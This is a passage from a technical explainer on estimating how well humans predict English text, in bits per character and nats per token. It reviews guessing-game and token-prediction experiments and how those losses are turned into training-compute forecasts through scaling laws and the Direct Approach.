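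Betting also has its own bias because, as Mahoney points out, people tend to give unlikely events too much probability, which raises their loss. A player who always keeps 5% of their capital on letters that never come up, and otherwise bets perfectly, loses an extra 0.07 bits per letter.

### The Mechanical Turk experiment

Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk*, ran by far the largest experiment of this kind, collecting 172,954 predictions from 683 people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They tried betting first, but returned to Shannon's game because most people found it so tedious to set odds on 27 symbols for every letter that they gave up.

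Subjects guessed 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* letter by letter. The sentences averaged 151 characters, and subjects got as many guesses for each sentence as it had characters, so most ran out before the end. The share of letters guessed correctly on the first try rose from under 20% with no context to nearly 80% at the 100th character. This result supports Shannon over some smaller studies that had found no benefit from more than about 32 letters of context.

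Ren and colleagues calculated the upper bound at each position up to the 70th character, where it reached its lowest value of 1.41 bits. To estimate the bound for unlimited context, they fitted Hilberg's formula to these 70 values. With all the data, the limit h was 1.39 bits, only 0.02 bits lower. They note that a curve with h = 0 would also fit reasonably well over such a short range.

Ren and colleagues' headline figure is lower, at 1.22 bits, because it uses only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per letter among those that reached the 70th character. They argue that entropy concerns the best possible prediction, so weak sessions only loosen the bound. But choosing sessions by their results also favors easy sentences, lucky guesses and any participants who cheated by searching for the sentence online, which the researchers could not prevent. The result is therefore not guaranteed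 to be an upper bound for the full set of sentences. The figure of about 1.4 is safer, though it describes online workers of varying skill and effort.

The large sample also shows that the earlier, smaller experiments could establish little. When Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis with random sets of 100 sessions, 90% of the estimates fell between 1.12 and 1.47 bits. The average was 1.34 bits, compared with 1.41 for sets of 1,000. Small samples miss many of the rare letters that take many guesses, which makes the text look more predictable than it is. Shannon's estimate of 1.3 bits may be too low for this reason.

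### The same score as a bound and as a human loss

People use these results both as upper bounds on the entropy of the text and as estimates of human predictor loss. If a subject is bored or careless, the entropy bound becomes looser but remains valid. The estimate of human loss, however, becomes too high.

A betting score is the player's own loss. Shannon's upper bound only approximates the subject's loss, because it is the loss of an imaginary predictor who ranks the letters as the subject does but gives each rank a probability that doesn't change from position to position. If asked for probabilities, a subject who knows when a guess is likely to be right would have a lower loss than this predictor, while a badly overconfident subject would have a higher one.

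A good human score is weak evidence about the irreducible loss, because the experiments cannot separate the text's entropy from the person's KL divergence. Someone who scores 1.3 bits could be predicting text with an entropy of 1.2 bits almost perfectly, or missing most of the regularities in text with an entropy of 0.4 bits.

Differences between people show that the divergence can be large. Moradi, Grzymala-Busse and Roberts (1998), in *Entropy of English text*, asked eight people to guess the 32nd letter of 100 passages from each of four books. For a signal processing textbook, the upper bounds ranged from 1.62 to 2.28 bits depending on the person. The text had the same entropy for all of them, so the differences must come from the guessers and from chance. In Cover and King's first experiment, the worst player's loss was 0.61 bits per letter higher than the best player's, and the committee's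 loss was 0.04 bits lower than the best player's.

Ren and colleagues also cite a 2019 language model that scored 1.08 bits on Wikipedia text reduced to the same 27 symbols. This is below their best human figure, though the model had different text and more context. The models that Scheibner and colleagues tested with 100 characters of context scored between Shannon's two bounds. With longer context, models have scored well below 1 bit on ordinary web pages, and no one could have told from the human scores that prediction could improve this much.

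### From letters to tokens

The table converts the results into nats per token, assuming four or five characters per token.

| Result | Bits per character | Nats per token, 4 characters | Nats per token, 5 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, lower bound | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Shannon, upper bound | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Cover and King, committee | 1.25 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Cover and King, best of 12 players | 1.29 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
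| Cover and King, worst of 12 players | 1.90 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Ren and colleagues, all sessions | 1.39 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Ren and colleagues, best 1,000 sessions | 1.22 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

The human figures are all at least 3.4 nats per token, except Shannon's lower bound, which is not a score anyone achieved. Chinchilla's loss is far lower, at about 1.94. Gwern's human level of 0.7 bits per character is close to Shannon's lower bound and far below every human score in the table, so these experiments do not support it as a measure of human performance.

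Whether a model seems to match the human results can depend on the assumed token length. Zhong and colleagues describe their model's loss of 2.56 nats per token as consistent with Shannon's 1 bit per character, assuming three to four characters per token, which gives 0.92 to 1.23 bits per character. At the 4.79 characters per token that Scheibner and colleagues measured for another tokenizer on web text, the same loss would be 0.77 bits per character.

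Even with the right token length, the converted figures are for easier text than models predict, because the subjects never had to predict capitals, digits or punctuation. Teahan and Cleary found that reducing a text to 27 symbols improved its compression by about 10%, so human losses per character would probably be somewhat higher on full text.

The choice of book matters about as much. In Teahan and Cleary's tests, the compression program PPM needed 2.01 bits per character for *Jefferson the Virginian* and 2.24 for a Thomas Hardy novel. After training on Malone's other volumes, PPM reached 1.49 bits on the last chapter of the biography but 1.73 on the short passage that Cover and King had used. A different choice of 75 letters could therefore have changed the human scores noticeably. Web text also includes product lists, page menus and computer code. Some of this is more repetitive than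 a biography and some is much harder to guess, so it is unclear whether people would predict web text better or worse overall.

The subjects' effort and circumstances also differed. Shannon's subject could consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies, and Cover and King's players had to weigh 27 stakes for every letter. Someone giving quick answers about web pages would probably do worse.

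Finally, the letter game gives people help that a token predictor does not get. Adding up the losses on a word's letters is mathematically sound, because the probability of the word is the product of the probabilities of its letters, each given the ones before. But a player who would never have thought of "Virginian" can guess most of the remaining letters after learning that the word starts with V, I and R. The same player might give the whole word almost no probability if asked in advance. A person's loss on whole tokens is therefore likely to be higher than the sum of their losses on the letters.

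## Measuring people and models on the same next tokens

The most direct way to estimate the human predictor loss is to have people predict the same tokens as models. But nobody can give a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary, and asking only about the correct token would reveal the answer.

Psychologists have long used a workaround called the cloze task. Many people complete the same unfinished sentence, and the share who produce a word serves as its probability. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) uses data sets with about 40 to 90 responses per word. Often nobody produced the word that came next, so its estimated probability is zero and its loss is infinite. To avoid this, Nair and Oh estimate the probability of a word that C of N people produced as (C + 1)/(N + V) instead of C/N, and they try values of V from 50 to 2,000.

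That works for explaining reading times, but it cannot give a human loss. With 40 responses, a word that nobody produced has a loss of 4.5 nats if V is 50 and 7.6 nats if V is 2,000. For a word that everybody produced, the losses are 0.8 and 3.9 nats. The reading times fitted about equally well with every value of V, so they do not help to choose one. More responses would help, but Oh and Linzen (2025) estimate in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that telling two unlikely words apart would take many millions of participants.

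### The claim that people have a perplexity of 12

Shlegeris and colleagues found that an often quoted figure for human perplexity, about 12, did not come from people predicting text. They traced it to a 2017 paper by Shen and colleagues. Steve Omohundro gave the figure in a 2020 presentation on GPT-3, alongside a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3, which would make people much better predictors than the model.

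Shen and colleagues asked people to rate sentences from 0, for "clearly inhuman", to 3, for "clearly human". They divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s to get a score for each source of sentences. Then they fitted a cubic curve to the scores and perplexities of their language models, the best of which was a small LSTM, an older kind of neural network. They extended the curve far beyond those models to estimate a perplexity for humans. A cubic can bend sharply outside the range of its data, so the result is weak evidence of human performance.

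Even a sound extrapolation would have estimated the perplexity of a model whose sentences people rate as highly as human ones, which concerns writing rather than prediction. The figure of 12 is also easy to misread because it is a perplexity per word. It equals 2.5 nats per word, or roughly 1.9 nats per token if four tokens make three words. After that conversion, it would put human performance at about Chinchilla's loss. Shlegeris and colleagues also note that the two figures in the presentation come from different collections of text, though they consider this a minor problem.

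OpenAI put human perplexity on LAMBADA at 1 to 2 but cited no source. LAMBADA tests guessing single words selected because they depend on a broad context, so the figure would not apply to ordinary text.

### Guessing the most likely token

Shlegeris and colleagues ran two experiments, which they first released in 2022 and published in revised form in 2024. In the first, players on a website read a random passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and typed the token they thought most likely to come next, without giving any probabilities. The site then revealed the correct token and asked for the one after it. The 60 players were staff and advisers of the AI safety lab Redwood Research and members of a Facebook group. They earned $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses. Players couldn't type line breaks and a few other invisible tokens, so the researchers left out the 6.3% of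 questions whose answer was one of these tokens.

The players were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about 125 million parameters, did better than every player.

Practice made little difference over the range tested. Seven players guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took roughly five hours, and got between 26% and 32% of them right. With 500 guesses, each score has a standard error of two percentage points, so these players may all have been about equally good.

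The models could have had an unfair advantage if their training data contained the test passages. Shlegeris and colleagues checked for this by comparing three models on text from the Pile that had been in their training data and on text held out from it.

| Model | Accuracy, training text | Accuracy, held-out text | Perplexity per token, held-out text | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 48.1% | 48.3% | 29.3 ± 11.2 | 3.38 |
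| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 54.5% | 54.7% | 17.8 ± 7.8 | 2.88 |
| GPT-J-6B | 57.9% | 58.0% | 12.5 ± 4.4 | 2.53 |

The accuracies on the two kinds of text are almost identical, so memorised passages cannot explain a lead of 20 points or more.

Tokenization is a more serious problem, because a player may know which word is coming but not where the tokenizer splits it. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were complete words, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. Players' unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of this. But the filter also removes many rare names, which tokenizers usually split into pieces, and models know far more names than any player does. So the smaller gap could mean that the full test was unfair to people, or that the filtered test left out much of what models do better.

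Goldstein and colleagues (2022) also found a smaller gap, in a study that used whole words throughout. They had 50 people predict the words of a podcast transcript. The group's pooled answers were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2. Pooling answers usually improves accuracy, so a typical participant probably scored below 28%. Shlegeris and colleagues cite this study as the closest earlier work to their own.

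For a calibrated predictor, these accuracies give only a lower bound on the loss. If its top guess is right 29% of the time, its loss is at least −ln 0.29, or 1.24 nats, because no token can have a higher probability than the top guess. The loss could be several times higher, depending on how the predictor spreads the rest of its probability. For GPT-J's accuracy of 58%, the bound is 0.54 nats, far below its loss of 2.53 nats.

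### Inferring a loss from pairs of tokens

The second experiment was an attempt to measure the human loss itself. Its 54 participants were recruited from the same two groups. Each read up to 120 tokens from the start of a web page and saw two candidates for the next token. One was the correct token and the other came from GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model. The participant stated how likely the first candidate was to be correct, choosing from eleven answers between 1% and 99%. Nineteen people completed a set of 40 questions and eleven completed a set of 80, for a total of 1,640 comparisons.

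#### The estimator

Let y be the correct token, and let h(x) be the probability that people would give to token x in the same context. If someone considers x twice as likely as y, the ratio r(x, y) = h(x)/h(y) is 2. The probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, so adding up these ratios over the whole vocabulary gives 1/h(y), and

h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

Comparisons alone therefore determine the probability that humans assign to the correct token. But the sum has about 50,000 terms, most of them tiny because most tokens make no sense in a given context.

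Importance sampling is a way to estimate such a sum from a few terms. It draws terms at random, favouring those likely to be large, and divides each by its chance of being drawn to correct for the favouritism. Shlegeris and colleagues drew the rival tokens from GPT-2 small. If g(x) is the probability that GPT-2 small gives to x, and n is the number of draws, then

g(y)/h(y) ≈ (1/n) Σ [g(y)/g(x)] · r(x, y)

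The method estimates g(y)/h(y) instead of 1/h(y) to reduce noise, since every term is close to 1 if people and GPT-2 small roughly agree. The logarithm of g(y)/h(y) is the human loss on that token minus the model's. Averaging this difference over all contexts gives the difference between the two overall losses, and adding the known loss of GPT-2 small gives the human loss.

Suppose the context is "a cup of", the text continues with "tea", and the vocabulary has only three words. The table shows ten draws from GPT-2 small, with each word drawn exactly in proportion to its probability.

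| Token | g, GPT-2 small | h, person | Ratio to "tea" | Term in the sum | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| coffee | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| sugar | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The ten terms add up to 20, so their average is 2. The person's loss is therefore ln 2, or 0.69 nats, above the model's. The model's loss is −ln 0.5, also 0.69 nats, so the person's loss is 1.39 nats. This equals −ln 0.25, the loss for the probability the person gave to "tea", even though the person was never asked for that probability. When the model draws "tea" itself, there is nothing to compare, so the website enters a ratio of 1.

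#### The reward

Knowing where the second candidate comes from can bias the person's answer. The person in the example gives "sugar" and "tea" a probability of 0.25 each, so the correct input to the estimator is 50%. But if they also know that GPT-2 small often produces "tea" (probability 0.5) and rarely produces "sugar" (0.1), they should suspect that "sugar" is the real continuation. The odds are 0.25 × 0.5 to 0.25 × 0.1, or five to one, so their best answer is 83%.

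Shlegeris and colleagues removed the incentive to reason this way by weighting the score. If the correct token is x, the player's score is the weight g(x) times the logarithm of the probability the player gave to x. In the example, "sugar" is the correct token five times as often as "tea", but its weight is a fifth as large (0.1 against 0.5). The two effects cancel, so the player's expected score is highest at 50%. The cancellation works whatever the player believes about GPT-2 small, provided the player tries to maximise the score. The website also shifted and scaled the scores so that an answer of 50% always earned zero.

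#### The result

People had a higher perplexity than the language models. Shlegeris and colleagues describe the differences as much larger than 0.5 bits per token, a factor of 1.4 in perplexity. For tokens of 4.5 characters, the average in the study's text, Shannon's bounds imply a perplexity of 7 to 60. The human estimate is above that range, so it corresponds to a loss of more than 4 nats per token. The plotted perplexities of the models, which included GPT-2 medium, are close to those in the table of held-out results above.

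### Errors that could change the result

The published intervals cover two standard errors and reflect only the choice of contexts. Of the 120 contexts, 80 came from eight texts, so the sample contains less information than 120 independent contexts would. If the difference in loss varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 3 nats, 120 independent contexts would give an interval of about ±0.55 nats. A different sample of pages could therefore change the estimate noticeably, but would be very unlikely to reverse a large gap. The result also held when Shlegeris and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random half of the participants, and when they kept only the 84 contexts in which the correct token was a word.

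A second error comes from the small number of draws. In the example, ten draws miss "sugar" 35% of the time. With six draws of "tea" and four of "coffee", the average term falls from 2 to 1.6 and the estimated gap from 0.69 to 0.47 nats. Rare draws with very large terms account for much of the sum, so a small sample usually underestimates the loss. Shlegeris and colleagues measured this effect by using GPT-2 small to estimate the loss of a 14-million-parameter model, which they could also calculate exactly. The true gap was 1.3 bits, and with about 40 draws per context the estimate was up to 0.5 bits too low. The human experiment had only about ten draws per context, so its error was probably larger. But this error tends to make people look better than they are, so it cannot explain why they did worse than the models.

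Limiting people to eleven answers biases the estimate in the other direction. No one could rate an alternative as less than 1/99 as likely as the correct token, however absurd it was. If people had compared the correct token with all 50,256 others, the ratios would have added up to at least about 508. The inferred probability of the correct token could not have exceeded 0.2%, and the human perplexity could not have been below 509. Absurd alternatives seldom come up in ten draws, so most of this error does not show up in the small sample. Collecting more comparisons with the same eleven answers would have made the human estimate worse, however well people predicted.

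To make the comparison fairer, Shlegeris and colleagues also rounded the models' ratios to the permitted answers. When they allowed only five or three answers, the models' perplexity rose substantially while the human perplexity hardly changed. This suggests that people's finer distinctions carried little information. It also means the test rewards giving extreme answers when they are justified, so a cautious person would score badly even with a good sense of which token is likelier.

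The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. It combines ratios from different people, so if they disagree, the estimated loss is higher than their average loss. Suppose one person gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.05. The estimator averages the reciprocals, 2 and 20, to get 11, which implies a probability of 1/11 and a loss of 2.40 nats. Their average loss is only 1.84 nats. Random inconsistency in one person's answers has a similar effect.

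Players may also have misunderstood the scoring, as some told the researchers. The instructions were to answer as if the rival were a random token, but the on-screen question was how confident they were that a token had appeared in the original text. A player whose probabilities exactly matched GPT-2 small's and who took the question literally would answer 50% every time. In the tea example, this player's loss would seem 0.41 nats higher than the model's, though the two are equal. The weighted score should have discouraged such answers, but only among players who understood it.

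Disagreement, rounding and misunderstanding all raise the estimated human loss, and nobody has measured their combined effect. Together they could plausibly reverse the comparison with a model as weak as GPT-2 small. They do not affect the first experiment, which involved no probabilities and in which people still did far worse than the models. It is therefore much more certain that people predict worse than larger models than that any particular estimate of the human loss is right. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that they have no good way to measure human perplexity precisely, only reasonable evidence that it is high.

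All the models in these experiments are several generations old. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of about 1.57 nats per token on recent web pages and predicts far better than GPT-J did on the Pile, although the texts differ. Doubts about whether people can match GPT-2 small hardly matter when comparing people with current models.

### Whether the contest was fair

Critics of the comparison objected that it shows only that models beat beginners. The participants in these experiments had at most a few hours of practice at predicting tokens, whereas a language model does nothing else in training. People call a Go program superhuman when it beats professionals who have trained for years and were the best of a large population.

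Shlegeris and colleagues partly accept this. They think some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat much larger models. The people who played for five hours are weak evidence for this, because five hours is very little time to learn a new skill. A better reason is that much of the models' advantage comes from knowledge that people wouldn't gain by practicing the game. Oh and Linzen give the example of a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born. A model trained on text containing this fact will predict "Tupelo", while many readers never knew it or have forgotten it. By their figures, an English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion.

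The human predictor loss measures how well people predict with whatever they have learned, not how efficiently they learned it. Some critics consider learning efficiency the fairer comparison, and the same figures suggest that people may learn more from each word than models do.

A deeper objection is that the game measures the wrong ability. A model receives the text directly, but a person has to read it, turn a vague expectation into a specific token and enter it on a website. The brain may predict words well during ordinary reading without making those predictions available to conscious guessing. Nair and Oh provide some support for this. They tried to explain how long readers spent on each word, and on four of six measures, GPT-2 small's probabilities did better than completions people had given. They then reduced the detail of the model's probabilities to the level of the human completions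 and found that the finer detail accounted for part of the advantage. Readers may therefore have more precise expectations than their guesses show.

But reading times also suggest that these hidden expectations are worse than a good model's. People read predictable words faster, so a model that predicts as people do should give low probability to the words they read slowly. Oh and Linzen report that better models explained reading times better at first, but that this reversed in studies from about 2022 on, as models began to assign words higher probabilities than readers did. The mismatch was especially clear for proper names and worse for larger models. When a passage repeated earlier text, models, unlike people, predicted the repeated words with near certainty.

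This evidence helps answer the objection because it does not depend on anyone's skill at a guessing game. It is still indirect, since reading speed depends on more than prediction, and a worse fit to reading times does not by itself give an estimate of human-level loss. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary and propose experiments to test readers' knowledge and memory separately.

### A comparison on text from 2025 and 2026

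Nobody appears to have repeated the token experiments with current models. The closest recent study, *Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), uses Ukrainian text and letters rather than tokens. The researchers had 184 volunteers play Shannon's guessing game on news sentences, showing them the first 70 characters of each. They also measured the losses of nine language models on the same sentences. The sentences came from articles published between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

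The human guesses gave an upper bound of 1.20 bits per character. The models' losses ranged from 0.98, for the version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, to 0.72, for the version with 27 billion. The human figure is generous because Lavreniuk and colleagues discarded the worst 65% of sessions. With those sessions included, it was 1.83.

How many of the best sessions to keep is a matter of judgement, and it affects how people rank against the models. Keeping only the best fifth lowers the human figure to 0.90, below the smallest model's loss, and keeping only the best tenth lowers it to 0.33, below every model's. These low figures probably reflect the selection effects already seen in the Mechanical Turk experiment more than skill. Some participants reported that they could find the full sentences online, although the researchers had removed 30 suspicious sessions beforehand.

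The study's lower bound on the human loss is 0.60 bits, below the best model's 0.72, so the guesses do not strictly prove that the models predicted better than people. That bound is unusually loose. Lavreniuk and colleagues credit it to Shannon, but they sum q_i log₂ i, which is simpler than Shannon's expression. For the player in the previous section who needed one, two or three guesses for 70%, 20% and 10% of the letters, their sum gives 0.36 bits, while Shannon's expression gives 0.68.

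The human lower bound is derived from human guesses, so a better predictor can come close to it or go below it on text it has never seen. The study also takes the models' closeness to this bound as a sign of overfitting to news text, which does not follow. It does support the finding that people predict worse than even small modern models, although the models had capital letters and punctuation that the volunteers did not see.

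### Predicting text and producing it

Another recent result seems to suggest the opposite. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared Pythia models with human completions of 3,085 sentences, each completed by at least 100 people. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", common human answers included "hive", "swarm" and "wasp". The best-matching model, with 2.8 billion parameters, gave an average probability of only about 25% to words that three quarters of people produced. Larger models generally matched people better, but every model gave too little probability to the common human answers.

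This does not make people better at predicting text. The researchers scored the models on agreement with the participants, and people tend to agree with one another. The cloze task can also exaggerate how certain people are. Suppose 100 people each consider "swarm" the most likely next word, with a probability of 40%. If they all write down their most likely word, "swarm" gets a cloze probability of 100%. A model that gave it 40% would match their beliefs but seem to underestimate it badly.

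People also disagree about whether "human level" should mean producing a good continuation or predicting the actual one. Some critics of Shlegeris and colleagues argued that developers want models that write as well as people, so the proper test is whether a judge can tell a long generated text from a human one. On that test, people would have been far ahead of every model in the two experiments. Defenders of the prediction test replied that comparing text with human writing favours people by construction. If the standard is what a particular person would write, that person meets it perfectly, and no model can do better.

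Both sides can be right, because predicting the next token and writing coherently are different abilities. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people write more coherently than GPT-2 even though they seem to predict tokens less well. A model that matches the human loss on next-token prediction could therefore still write poorly, so that loss is a bad target for estimating the compute a model needs to write as well as a person.

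## Turning a target loss into a training compute estimate

A scaling law predicts loss from training compute. To estimate how much compute a human-level model would need, forecasters choose a loss that represents human-level performance and solve for compute, which takes only simple algebra. Choosing the target loss is hard. Two of the targets in use give answers more than fifteen orders of magnitude apart, even with the same Chinchilla constants.

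### Running the scaling law backwards

With a fixed amount of compute C, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The best split gives the lowest reducible loss, A/N^α + B/D^β, when training takes 6ND = C operations. At a fixed C, making the model 1% larger means using 1% less text. The size penalty then falls by about α% and the data penalty rises by about β%. At the best split the two changes cancel, so

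α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With these values, both penalties fall as the same power of compute:

reducible loss = K·(C/6)^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β) and K = A·G^(−α) + B·G^β

For a target reducible loss R, the compute is therefore

C = 6·(K/R)^(1/γ)

The original Chinchilla constants, at full precision, give K = 814 and γ = 0.155. The exponent 1/γ is then 6.46, so halving the reducible loss takes almost 90 times as much compute.

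The formula uses reducible loss, so if the target is a total loss, the floor E has to be subtracted first. Even if the target is already a reducible loss, the estimate depends on the fit that produced E, because K and γ come from the same fit. The formula also assumes that developers never run out of new text and that the two power laws continue far beyond the largest run in the fit.

### The loss of a human predictor

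The most obvious target is the human predictor loss. Using it assumes a model that predicts text as well as a person can also do what people do with text.

The token experiments put the human loss above 4 nats per token. With a floor of 1.69, a loss of 4 nats leaves 2.31 nats of reducible loss, and the formula gives about 2 × 10^17 operations, less than a thirtieth of the smallest fixed budget in the Chinchilla study. The figure is rough, because it lies outside the range of the fit and the human experiments used different text. But only a very large error would make the human loss a plausible target for human-level work, since small models already predict text better than people do and still can't do most of the work people do.

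### The loss at which benchmark scores reach human scores

Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions, and many of them come with a human score. Finnveden (2023), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, collected three posts that estimate how far language models would have to scale to reach top scores. The first post, from 2020, used the GPT-3 paper's results for eight models of different sizes. All eight had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed for efficient training. Plotting scores against model size would therefore have understated the benefit of scaling, so Finnveden plotted them against loss.

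Finnveden rescaled the scores so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best attainable result, which was usually about 5% above the reported human score. Finnveden then fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves to the scores in different categories of task, such as translation and reading comprehension, and converted loss to compute with Kaplan and colleagues' formula relating loss to model size and data, which has no irreducible loss term.

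Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, or about 2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $1 billion at the prices in the post. Finnveden thought that models would more likely than not reach them with five to six orders of magnitude more compute, or 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^29 operations. The later posts added PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4. GPT-4's average score on the four benchmarks available for it matched the trend.

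This method assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on benchmarks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little. It also assumes a shape for the curve relating loss to benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that S-curves predicted average scores across a tenfold increase in compute with a mean error of 6 percentage points. It projects that models will pass the human level of 80% on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, at around 6 × 10^25 operations.

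Interpreting a human score is harder. One critic of Finnveden's first post pointed out that people often disagree about the answers to ambiguous benchmark questions, so a model can match the human score by giving any plausible answer, without understanding why a careful person would choose one over another. The model T5 had already come close to the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, with no sign of transforming the economy.

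Finnveden answered that people and models have different strengths, so models would be far better than people at most tasks before they matched them on every question. But Finnveden thought that near-perfect scores would probably not be enough to automate most human work, and that these benchmarks gave little direct evidence about long-term planning or new scientific ideas. The benchmark target is therefore a reasonable guide to when models will do well on similar benchmarks, but a weak guide to when they will reach human-level ability in general.

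### The loss at which a model's text passes for human

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a target based on writing instead of prediction. The target is the reducible loss at which a judge cannot tell the model's text from human text over a long stretch. Epoch AI calls this method the Direct Approach.

The method assumes that if a judge cannot distinguish a model's research papers from human ones, the model has the skills that human papers show. If its papers lacked one of these skills, the judge could use the difference to identify the model.

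Barnett and Besiroglu measure indistinguishability by k-performance, the average number of tokens a judge needs to tell the model from a human expert with a set level of confidence. In their chess example, the samples are moves instead of tokens. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to identify a program, the program should play at about grandmaster level, because nearly all games end sooner.

A model may become competent well before it can imitate people closely, just as a Go program can beat every human player and still choose moves that no human would. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore describe their result as an upper bound on the compute needed.

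#### The sequential test

An ideal judge, deciding whether a human or a model wrote a text, knows each next token's true probability p in human writing and its probability q under the model. The judge starts with even odds and multiplies the odds in favour of a human by p/q after each token. If a token has a probability of 0.02 in human writing and 0.01 under the model, those odds double. The judge stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 either way, which corresponds to 90% confidence. The statistician Abraham Wald published the theory of such sequential tests in 1945.

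Each token adds ln(p/q) to the log-odds. If a human wrote the text, the average step is Σ p ln(p/q), the KL divergence, which equals the reducible loss if the fitted floor is the true entropy. The log-odds move up and down from token to token but drift towards the right answer at this average rate.

The judge stops at about +ln 9 or −ln 9, which is 2.197 in either direction, and is right 90% of the time. The average log-odds in favour of the right answer are then 0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197 = 1.758. By a result called Wald's identity, this average total equals the average number of steps times the average step, so

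k = 1.758 / (reducible loss)

Halving the reducible loss doubles the length of text that the judge needs.

The derivation first treats tokens as independent draws, although tokens in real text depend on each other. To extend it to language, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that the statistics of text do not change over time (stationarity) and that any sufficiently long text is representative of the whole (ergodicity). Under these assumptions, the evidence per token still converges to the KL divergence.

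When the text comes from the model, the evidence grows at the rate Σ q ln(q/p) instead of Σ p ln(p/q). A scaling law does not give this first rate. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) approximates it by treating the two rates as equal when the model is close enough to human writing.

#### The human slowdown factor

No real judge knows p and q. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person draws the same conclusions as the ideal judge but more slowly, dividing every change in the log-odds by a constant s, the slowdown factor. A human judge then needs s times as many tokens:

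k = 1.758·s / (reducible loss)

If the person instead uses the evidence correctly but notices only a fraction 1/s of it, the log-odds grow at the same average rate.

The table combines this formula with the original Chinchilla constants. It shows how many tokens a judge would need to identify a model with 90% confidence.

| Training compute (operations) | Reducible loss (nats) | Ideal judge | Slowdown 10 | Slowdown 50 |
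|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 (about Chinchilla's) | 0.22 | 8 | 79 | 390 |
| 2 × 10^25 (an estimate for GPT-4) | 0.13 | 14 | 140 | 680 |
| 10^28 | 0.050 | 35 | 350 | 1,800 |
| 10^33 | 0.0083 | 210 | 2,100 | 11,000 |

The relationship between compute and k-performance is linear only on logarithmic axes, although Barnett and Besiroglu describe it as linear. The length grows in proportion to compute raised to the power of about 0.155.

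#### A worked case

Suppose that a model has to pass for human over 10,000 tokens, and that the judge has a slowdown of 50 and stops at 90% confidence. An ideal judge would need 10,000/50 = 200 tokens, so the reducible loss has to be 1.758/200 = 0.0088 nats per token. The compute is then

C = 6 × (814/0.0088)^6.46 ≈ 7 × 10^32 operations

The rounded constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed give 1.3 × 10^33. Barnett and Besiroglu's formula for G omits the exponent 1/(α+β), but the omission changes the answer by less than 1% because the loss is not very sensitive to small departures from the best split between parameters and data.

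The estimated compute is more than 200 billion times the largest fixed budget in the Chinchilla study. The required reducible loss, 0.0088 nats, is less than half the variation that Kaplan and colleagues expected between random seeds. The formula also implies a model with 6 × 10^14 parameters trained on 2 × 10^17 tokens, about 14,000 times as much text as Llama 3 used. Nobody has that much human writing to train on, so the estimate is best read as the compute needed if suitable text were unlimited.

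#### The two unknown inputs

Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurements of the slowdown or of the length over which a model would need to pass for human, so they averaged estimates from members of the Epoch team. They wanted the length at which a model would be transformative, meaning its effects would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution.

| Input | 15th percentile | 85th percentile |
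|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor | 9.85 | 289 |
| Required length in tokens | 3,129 | 141,714 |

They modelled both as lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm is normally distributed. The ranges span factors of 29 and 45, and raising such factors to the power 6.46 gives a very wide range of compute. If the two inputs are independent and the original Chinchilla constants are exact, the median requirement is about 6 × 10^34 operations, and the 15th and 85th percentiles are about 4 × 10^27 and 8 × 10^41. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports a median of about 10^36 from running Epoch's code with the original constants, though its settings may differ from those in the table.

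Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a new method partly because an influential 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates compute from comparisons with the brain and other biological quantities, gives a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. Their own distribution is not clearly narrower, since its 95% range spans about 27 orders of magnitude under the same assumptions. They argue that their method is still better because experiments could narrow this range.

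About 8% of the distribution lies below 10^25 operations, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. Runs of that size had not produced transformative AI, so Barnett and Besiroglu moved probability towards higher values. They did not simply cut the distribution off at 10^25, because failure at that level also makes success slightly above it less likely.

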